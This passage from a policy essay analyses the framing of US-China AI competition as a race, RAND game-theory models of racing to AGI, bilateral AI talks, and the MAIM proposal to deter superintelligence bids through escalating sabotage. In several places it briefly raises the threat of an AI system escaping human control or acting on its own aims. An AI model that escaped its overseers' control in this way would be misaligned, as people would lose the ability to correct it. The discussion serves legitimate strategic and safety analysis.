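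The 1998 act also stayed in force. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for 0.75 WT did not fully meet the act's requirements. Bulgaria, by then a NATO member, had to wait 120 days after the president's report before it could leave Tier 3. In 2017 President Trump delegated writing the reports to the Secretary of Commerce. A 2024 printing of *Title 50* of the United States Code still gives the threshold as 2,000 MTOPS, unless the president sets another.

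## Competition in AI as a race

Officials designed the Cold War limits on computer exports to keep fast machines away from foreign weapons designers. The controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 were meant more broadly to keep the United States ahead of China in AI generally. Officials and company executives usually describe this contest as a race. The race frame is the view that AI competition has a finish line or a decisive lead, so that relative speed matters most. People who use it measure a country's lead in months or years and almost always name China as the rival.

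### From a two-generation lead to an arms race

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. One of the two halves of its final report, published in March 2021, was titled "Winning the Technology Competition". The report recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. It also recommended talking to China and Russia about how AI might destabilise a crisis, and asking both to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Congress put several of the recommendations into defence laws, so the report meets the first two parts of the test for a hardened frame. There was little evidence against the frame yet, and the two-generation goal lasted only eighteen months.

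In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Unlike the old aim, the new one has no point at which officials can say they have done enough. McNamara had the same trouble with counterforce when he kept asking for a ceiling. Sullivan's aim quickly went into regulations and outlasted the Biden administration, but the government no longer follows it strictly. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier AI chip under licence, which a government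 seeking the largest possible lead would not allow.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024 and called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Many people repeated the phrase, but Congress never set up the program, so the proposal fails the second part of the test.

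The first sentence of President Trump's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, places the United States in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan told agencies to find and remove rules that slow the industry down. AI companies had already described AI to the White House in these terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's view that in a global competition "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Both companies stood to gain from lighter rules.

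The plan clearly meets the first two parts of the test, but the third is less clear. In May 2025 the House of Representatives had voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the plan also told agencies to test advanced models for security risks and to fund research on how they work, so it did not treat all safety work as a handicap.

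Pentagon head Pete Hegseth took an "AI arms race" as given in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026. He ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the military within thirty days of release, and to treat slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match their users'. The memorandum came five years after a well-known argument that no such arms race existed.

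In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used a political scientist's definition, in which two comparable rivals push each other's military spending up by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have both military and civilian uses.

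This is weaker evidence against Hegseth's memorandum than it would have been in 2021. The spending figure is old, and the line between civilian and military AI has blurred, since a model good at writing software can also be good at breaking into it. Scharre's warning about haste holds up better. Schedule pressure led the makers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Scharre expected belief in an AI race to lead armed forces to cut testing in the same way, even if the belief was wrong.

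### The Manhattan Project comparison

The commission's comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, implies a government programme with a clear goal and a rival close behind. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal but no close rival. By 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, and in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the German effort had ended. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Most of them had joined because they feared a German bomb, but the war with Japan gave them other reasons to continue.

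Winning the race to the bomb also gained the United States less than the comparison suggests. The American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948, and Soviet spies helped end it a year later. AI models are easier to steal than uranium plants because they are files.

A better argument for a government programme is that one well-guarded project could end the race among American companies, make theft harder, and let officials insist on safety tests that no company would risk doing alone. But it would also signal to China that the United States was trying to win outright. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, but the order created a more modest project, in which the Department of Energy is building an AI platform for scientific research rather than AGI.

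### The RAND model

In late 2025, three RAND researchers modeled the AI race as a small game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). They started from the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians had devised in 1950, the year Paxson's team finished its bombing study. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

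Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them then develops AGI. The model has four quantities:

- A is the value of AGI to the country that develops it first.
- B is its value to the other country, which adopts it later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
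- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for example because an AI system escapes control or the rivalry turns into a war.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the shared cost whatever the first one does, so c does not affect the comparison. Accelerating gains the country (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive as long as first place is worth more than second. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to a rival that accelerates, and when the inequality holds, it is also the best reply to one that does not. Both countries then accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if neither had.

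Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating, before the shared cost, is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one country's expected result for a small and a large shared cost.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| c = 30 | Baseline | 60 | 14 |
| | Accelerate | 46 | 30 |

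With a cost of 10, accelerating is better in both columns, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 30, each country does best by copying the other, which makes this a coordination game. Both countries can then hold back without either being tempted to cheat.

They can do so only if they trust each other enough. Suppose a country thinks its rival will accelerate with probability q. Accelerating gains it 16 in either case, but causes the loss of 30 only if the rival would have held back. Accelerating is therefore the better choice when 16 is greater than 30(1 − q), or when q is above about 47 per cent. A government that thinks the odds are even will race, although it would much prefer that nobody did. RAND's analysts had found the same pattern in the 1950s with bombers parked in the open. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China need ways to check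 on each other in order to cooperate.

The paper describes its model as "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but it rests on a frame chosen beforehand: there are two countries, AGI arrives once, one country gets it first, and the only choice is how fast to go. The paper openly acknowledges this and lists eleven assumptions that later work could change. Some of those changes make a great difference to the model's results.

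### Changing the assumptions

Governments don't choose a pace once and for all. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round, AGI may or may not arrive, and both earn something from ordinary progress in AI while they wait. Suppose each promises to keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and to accelerate for good after a breach. Keep the values above with a shared cost of 10, which gave a prisoner's dilemma. Let each country earn 5 a year if both hold back and 4 if both race, and let a country that breaks the promise earn 7 in the year it does so. The formula in the paper then gives these results:

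| Chance that AGI arrives in a given year | Gain from keeping the promise, compared with breaking it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7 |
| 30% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 60% | −0.1 |
| 90% | −4.6 |

The promise holds until the chance of AGI arriving reaches about 59 per cent a year. That figure depends on invented numbers, but with other numbers the promise would still become harder to keep as AGI seemed closer. A country that cheats when AGI seems far off risks many years of punishment for a small chance of winning the prize first, whereas the punishment hardly matters when AGI seems close. This suggests that governments should try to agree early, as Gerard Smith wanted to do with MIRVs before either country had finished testing them. An agreement also requires each country to notice when the other cheats.

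Adding countries makes trust harder. Abraham and colleagues leave this case to future work, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also has the United States and China as its two players. Suppose that the shared cost is again 30 and that each rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back. With one rival, restraint saves a country 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average, more than the 16 it could gain by accelerating. With five rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is only about 33 per cent, so restraint saves about 10. The gain from accelerating also falls, because the prize now has six contenders. If an accelerating country is still 7/3 times as likely to come first as one that holds back, the gain is just under 11, so accelerating is now slightly better. In practice the players also include companies, whereas the model assumes that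 governments can set the pace of their own firms.

The model's most important assumption is that one reckless country causes all of the danger and a second adds none, which is why accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. If each country that accelerated instead lowered both countries' payoffs by 20, accelerating would gain a country 16 and lose it 20 whatever the other did, so both would hold back even if they distrusted each other completely. RAND's assumption makes sense if the first AGI settles the contest, because then only one project can cause a disaster. It makes much less sense if several countries will build such systems. If each reckless project has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, two projects raise the chance to 19 per cent.

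The size of the cost, c, is also unknown. Suppose that losing control of AI would lower each country's payoff by 500. If accelerating makes this 2 percentage points more likely, c is 10 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it makes this 6 points more likely, c is 30 and they can hold back together. Nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell 2 points from 6, and the two governments may well estimate it differently, though the model assumes they share the same beliefs. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a related puzzle. In the usual theory of investment, high uncertainty is a reason to wait, yet both countries are investing faster while admitting that AGI could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this with a game in which each country fears that the other will reach AGI first.

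### How long a lead would last

Without a finish line, the prize for coming first depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Suppose the leader earns 8 a year more than the follower. A ten-year lead is worth 80, as in the example above. A three-month lead is worth 2, so a country gains only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 by accelerating. Even the small shared cost of 10, which was not enough to stop the race before, is now twenty-five times that gain.

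Abiri thinks leads in AI are short. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that soon disappears. The evidence is good, but it compares only models that companies have released, and laboratories keep stronger ones to themselves. A two per cent gap on a test is also a poor guide to how many months it would take to close, and scores bunch together when most systems can answer most of the questions.

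Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, argues that a country would collect the benefits of AGI over years of use rather than all at once, and that accidents, misuse and disruption would reduce them. A country that adopted AI later but handled the damage better could therefore overtake the one that built it first. Jackson follows colleagues in dividing the competition into five races, including those to adopt AI across the economy and to use it in the armed forces. The fifth is to avoid a disaster caused by cutting corners on safety, though "race" is an odd word for a goal that countries can only achieve together.

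The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI may speed up AI research. If the leader's systems design better systems, which in turn design better ones, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also report the political scientist James Fearon's objection that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. This is the most important disagreement in the debate. People who expect a runaway lead put A − B very high, and if it is high enough, racing is the best choice in the RAND model at almost any risk. The same model gives little reason to hurry if rivals are expected to copy each advance within months.

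Abiri also argues that rules do not slow innovation much. He notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry, and that clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. This is plausible for rules about labelling or liability. It is less convincing for rules that would matter most in a race, such as a ban on using a powerful model until outsiders have tested it, because such a rule is meant to cause delay. The better argument is that a few weeks' delay matters little if the lead is not decisive.

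### The dangers of racing and of falling behind

Rendall and colleagues think that a country racing for superintelligence could lose, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. The risk of war comes partly from speed, since governments under pressure might let machines decide on nuclear launches. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, the "dead hand". AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides in a crisis might believe they were ahead. And if one side feared that the other's AI would soon find its submarines and mobile missiles, it might be quick to strike even if the fear was unfounded. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search. But a programme with a real prospect of a decisive lead would give rivals a strong reason to sabotage it, and the MAIM proposal makes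 such sabotage a strategy.

The loss of control has no close parallel in the earlier arms races, because a superintelligent system, unlike a bomb, might act on its own aims. In that case neither country would have won anything. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to improve AI safety on its own as well as with others, and to avoid provoking a race. They think China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues similarly mention signs that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If that is right, Americans are making the same mistake as in the missile gap, when analysts inferred the Soviet programme from their own fears. But intentions can change faster than laboratories can catch up, and it would be hard to prove that China had no project to build superintelligence.

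The case for the race frame is strongest when it doesn't depend on a finish line. Scharre, who rejects the term "arms race", thinks that early adopters of AI will gain large advantages. He cites the industrial revolution, in which no country crossed a finish line but those that fell behind suffered terribly. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. China's share of the world's manufacturing fell from about a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62 per cent. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

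AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. Defenders need to find the flaws in their software before attackers do, so a lag of even a few months could matter. Speed may also have diplomatic benefits. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable.

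These are good reasons to invest in AI, use it widely and protect it from theft, but weaker reasons to skip tests. The countries that gained most from the industrial revolution did so over decades, by putting machines into thousands of factories, which is closer to Jackson's long race than to a sprint. In the RAND model, too, a country that is sure its rival will race should race as well, but the only way to go faster in the model is to take resources away from safety. The model doesn't cover a government that goes faster by buying more chips or training more engineers.

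### Proposals to slow down

Some people at the companies in the race have asked for it to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

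Amodei gave details in November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing and that let the government block dangerous training. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposal challenges the race frame but also concedes to it, because the effect of a wait depends on the size of the American lead over China. A 75-day wait would use up about a fifth of a one-year lead and more than four-fifths of a three-month lead. If China waited as well, the lead would not shrink.

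As the coordination game would predict, each executive would prefer to go slower if the others did, and none has stopped in the meantime. Their critics see self-interest. *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's own view from September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

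The proposals show that the race frame has not closed off the discussion so far. But none of them has become law yet, and the main argument against them still relies on the race frame.

### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials supported the talks because they would show Washington how far China had got and where it was vulnerable, a reason consistent with seeing AI as a race.

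The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to make the dialogue permanent, hold another session by November and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

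"Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for all AI, not only for systems that far outperform people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but Chinese announcements kept "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), for example, refers to a channel for "AI-related incidents". The difference matters because the two governments had not publicly defined an incident when the agreement came out, and a stolen model, a runaway program and a failed safety test are quite different things to report to a rival. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

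Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods would be useful because a country can adopt a better test without slowing down. It would also help each side begin to learn what the other worries about, which both would need to know for any later agreement on pace.

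The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. He added that competition between the two countries would not affect this. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination on AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control, but there is no mention of a military agreement. Neither account mentions the dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. On the same day, Trump spoke against global AI rules at the wider summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

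The dialogue therefore does not limit the speed of AI development. The nearest Cold War precedent for the incident channel, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, did not limit weapons development either, and the first limits on their missiles came nine years later. Talks can still make cooperation more likely in the coordination game, because a government that knows more about its rival has less reason to assume the worst. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

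## Deterrence as a model for superintelligence

A country that expects its rival to win the AI race permanently has a reason to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy around that reason. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt had chaired the US national commission on AI, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper's central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), and critics have mostly judged the idea by how closely it resembles MAD.

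### The proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang feared that a state might use superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all mental tasks, to dominate other states. They also feared that terrorists might use powerful AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and that the makers of a superintelligence might lose control of it. Their strategy has three parts. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and trained models away from terrorists. Competitiveness would strengthen the American economy and armed forces, partly by making AI chips at home. Deterrence, through MAIM, would deal with the other great powers.

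*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) begins its case for MAIM with an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces their successors and a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. The leading state could then develop weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including missile defences good enough to cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on its promises of good behaviour, because nobody could enforce them. If it lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have grounds for sabotage whether or not the leading state keeps control of its AI.

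The sabotage would come in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project. It could then covertly spoil a training run, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres or their power supply. If this failed, it could bomb the data centres. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a great power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers routinely prepare to act against rivals' technology. The paper's policies would make this situation less dangerous. States would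 tell each other what they could not tolerate, build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them in ways that look like preparation for a breakout, and gradually accept inspections.

The paper makes two claims that readers often treated as one. It predicts that rivals will sabotage a bid for superintelligence, and it advises them to preserve each other's ability to do so. One of its authors conceded that the paper could have been clearer about this, in a comment under an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

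The advice also works against the nonproliferation part of the strategy. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that someone who wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest grade of computer security, which is meant to hold off the most capable states. But lax security would also let terrorists get hold of a model. The strategy needs security that can stop criminals but not Chinese intelligence. That level of security may exist, but once China had stolen a model, Chinese security would have to keep it from everyone else.

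### Setting MAIM beside nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | Much of a country's population and industry | An AI project, and other targets only at the last step |
| The trigger | A launch, which satellites and radar detect within minutes | Gradual progress in research, which spies may or may not notice |
| What has to survive | Enough missiles to retaliate after a first strike | The means of sabotage, until the rival's AI can block them |
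| When the threat comes due | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What restraint brings | A country that does not attack is left alone | Safety from sabotage, if rivals can tell that it is holding back |

MAIM is strongest on survivability, because hackers, agents and missiles do not depend on the data centres of the country that uses them. A state can therefore fall behind in AI and still threaten the leader. But Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent an attack, which would give the leader a way to escape the threat by moving faster.

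MAD combined protected forces with exposed cities. In MAIM, data centres replace cities as the targets that both sides leave open to attack. Unlike cities, data centres are where the feared weapon would come from, so MAIM is closer to what strategists in the 1960s called counterforce, which targets the enemy's weapons, than to assured destruction. Mazarr of RAND writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", in which neither side could gain by striking first. He is right about the doctrine that McNamara described in public, but the American war plan aimed most of its weapons at Soviet forces. MAIM therefore does have a Cold War precedent in counterforce targeting, which made crises more dangerous.

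*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, makes the longest comparison between MAD and MAIM. It lists seven things that made MAD work, including a clear red line, knowledge of who attacked, and a retaliation that would almost certainly succeed. It finds that MAIM fails on four of these and is doubtful on the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this list is irrelevant because MAIM is preemption and does not depend on retaliation, so a state that wrecks a rival's project need not survive a first strike or prove who did what. This is a fair answer to two of the seven items, and it helps with a third, the risk of losing control of AI, because that risk gives rivals another reason to intervene. It does not resolve the problems with red lines and visibility, or the doubt that sabotage would work.

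Acting first is also riskier than retaliating, because a government that bombs a nuclear power's data centres still has its own cities to lose. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same warning in support of deterrence, because it is vague about where the line lies and yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because rivals may not have wanted to take it down.

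The historical evidence for MAIM's prediction is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the Iranian case as their model. None of the targeted states had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, and the United States did not attack the Soviet programme while the Americans still had a nuclear monopoly. Governments have used force to stop weak states from getting a decisive weapon, but they have been much more careful with strong ones.

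### Seeing a bid for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold explains why a rival's progress is hard to detect. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and cannot be photographed. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, trained at much lower cost than comparable American models, senior officials in Washington said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence agency to follow, and it is spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Finally, spies who can see a rival's research well enough to judge it can also steal it, so the rival cannot tell whether they intend to monitor the work or take it.

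Arnold worries that a country buying chips for a national cloud service might look as if it were racing for superintelligence, and that a real breakthrough might go unnoticed abroad. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid in 5 per cent of years, and that a fairly good intelligence service raises the alarm in 90 per cent of those years and 10 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 years, it would catch 45 of the 50 real bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a third of its alarms would be genuine. To get that above half, it would have to raise false alarms in fewer than 5 per cent of the years without a bid. American agencies did worse than this during the missile gap, even though they were forecasting objects as large as rockets.

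Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but they say this risk comes from the race itself, because states that cannot see each other's projects would be frightened even without MAIM.

Their second answer is that escalating in small steps makes each error less harmful. A false alarm would lead to a protest or a minor act of sabotage before it led to missiles, and the accused country could open its data centres to show its innocence. This helps if both sides have time to escalate slowly. In Arnold's worst case they do not, because each side expects the other to attack once it thinks superintelligence is close, and so prefers to attack earlier. RAND's analysts had feared that unprotected bombers would create the same incentive to attack early.

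Hendrycks and Khoja propose making intelligence recursion a red line. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that rivals could act on that line in time. He argues that programming tools develop gradually into systems that do research alone, so a state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time for sabotage. They also argue that vague lines often work, just as a law against "unreasonable" conduct still restrains people.

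Their point about vagueness is sound for threats that a state can carry out easily and often. Courts gradually settle what a word means over thousands of cases, but states could learn the meaning of MAIM's red line that way only through a series of attacks. Abecassis also finds the scheme circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would solve this with earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or concentrating computing power, though he admits that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

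### Would sabotage deter?

Eight days after the paper appeared, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the best-known objection to it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a state that halts its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one whose programme is destroyed by a rival, since both lose the programme. A state that expects sabotage may therefore as well carry on and hope to succeed.

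A little algebra shows where this argument holds. A country can stay below the red line or cross it. Four quantities matter:

- W is what it gains by crossing and succeeding, after allowing for the chance that it loses control of its AI.
- M is the value of the programme it can keep if it stays below the line.
- H is any harm from the sabotage beyond the loss of the programme.
- s is the chance that sabotage stops it.

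Crossing the line is worth (1 − s)W − sH on average. The threat deters if this is less than M, which means that

s > (W − M) / (W + H).

The table gives the chance of successful sabotage that deterrence requires, with invented values.

| | W = 100 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint means giving up AI, no extra harm (M = 0, H = 0) | No chance below 100% is enough | No chance below 100% is enough |
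| Restraint leaves a useful programme (M = 50, H = 0) | 50% | 95% |
| Sabotage causes wider harm (M = 0, H = 100) | 50% | 91% |
| Both (M = 50, H = 100) | 25% | 86% |

Rehman and colleagues describe the first row, where a state loses nothing by trying, while Hendrycks and Khoja defend the second. They want to forbid only the most dangerous methods, so a state that complies keeps most of AI's benefits. They add that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that hardening its data centres would reveal its intentions. When the stakes are modest, Hendrycks and Khoja have the stronger argument.

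*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), argues that superintelligence would let a state completely dominate its rivals. The more a government believes this, the closer to certain sabotage must be to deter it. Threatening wider harm helps only if that harm is very large. Abecassis describes adding such a threat as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes the attempt fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes the harm outweigh the gains even if the attempt succeeds. Denial is usually the more stable of the two, but MAIM would have to give it up to be a strong enough deterrent.

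Nobody knows how likely sabotage is to succeed. Abecassis notes that developers check a model's performance constantly during training and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in a few places. Both can be right, because stopping one training run takes far fewer attacks than stopping a country's AI industry. MAIM requires a state to be able to stop at least individual training runs, for as long as its rival keeps trying.

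### The argument over equilibrium

Soon after the paper came out, other critics objected that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would want to change their choice alone. Under MAD, holding fire is an equilibrium because an attacker would die too. Under MAIM, these critics argue, superintelligence is a prize of perhaps unlimited value and sabotage can only delay it, so racing is better than holding back whatever the rival does.

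The literal claim is too strong, because John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random. The critics' version depends mostly on the unlimited prize. As W grows in the formula above, the required chance of successful sabotage approaches 100 per cent, so no imperfect threat could restrain a government that would take any gamble to win, and assured destruction would fail against it too.

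A better version of the objection is that MAIM's equilibrium is unpleasant. Root models a one-off race between the United States and China, and the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Cooperation becomes possible when the model also counts the accumulating dangers of misuse, proliferation and loss of control. Abecassis saw similar sabotage in tabletop exercises, where players acting for the two governments usually sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both AI programmes, but in the games he had seen, no amount of espionage, hacking or even bombing stopped them. The sample is small, but this slower race is stable enough, though it is not deterrence. Supporters of MAIM could still call it a partial success if safety researchers made good use of the extra time.

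Delaney estimates the probability of each step in MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect a near-total loss of power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which Delaney does not mention, that the attacks cause this delay and the United States refuses to back down.

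### Restraint, resilience and riding it out

Mazarr proposes the reverse of MAIM, a promise by the two countries not to attack each other's AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, in some fields long before others, and discoveries to take years to become weapons or products. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. The more immediate danger is a series of separate shocks, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen or an AI system that escapes control, and bombing China's data centres would prevent few of them.

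He calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- public commitments not to attack AI programmes, with some openness to make them believable
- better intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, protecting infrastructure and preparing the public to cope with disruption

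He considers the last element the most important. He compares it to a protected second strike, because a country that can absorb an attack and respond gives its rival no reason to attack.

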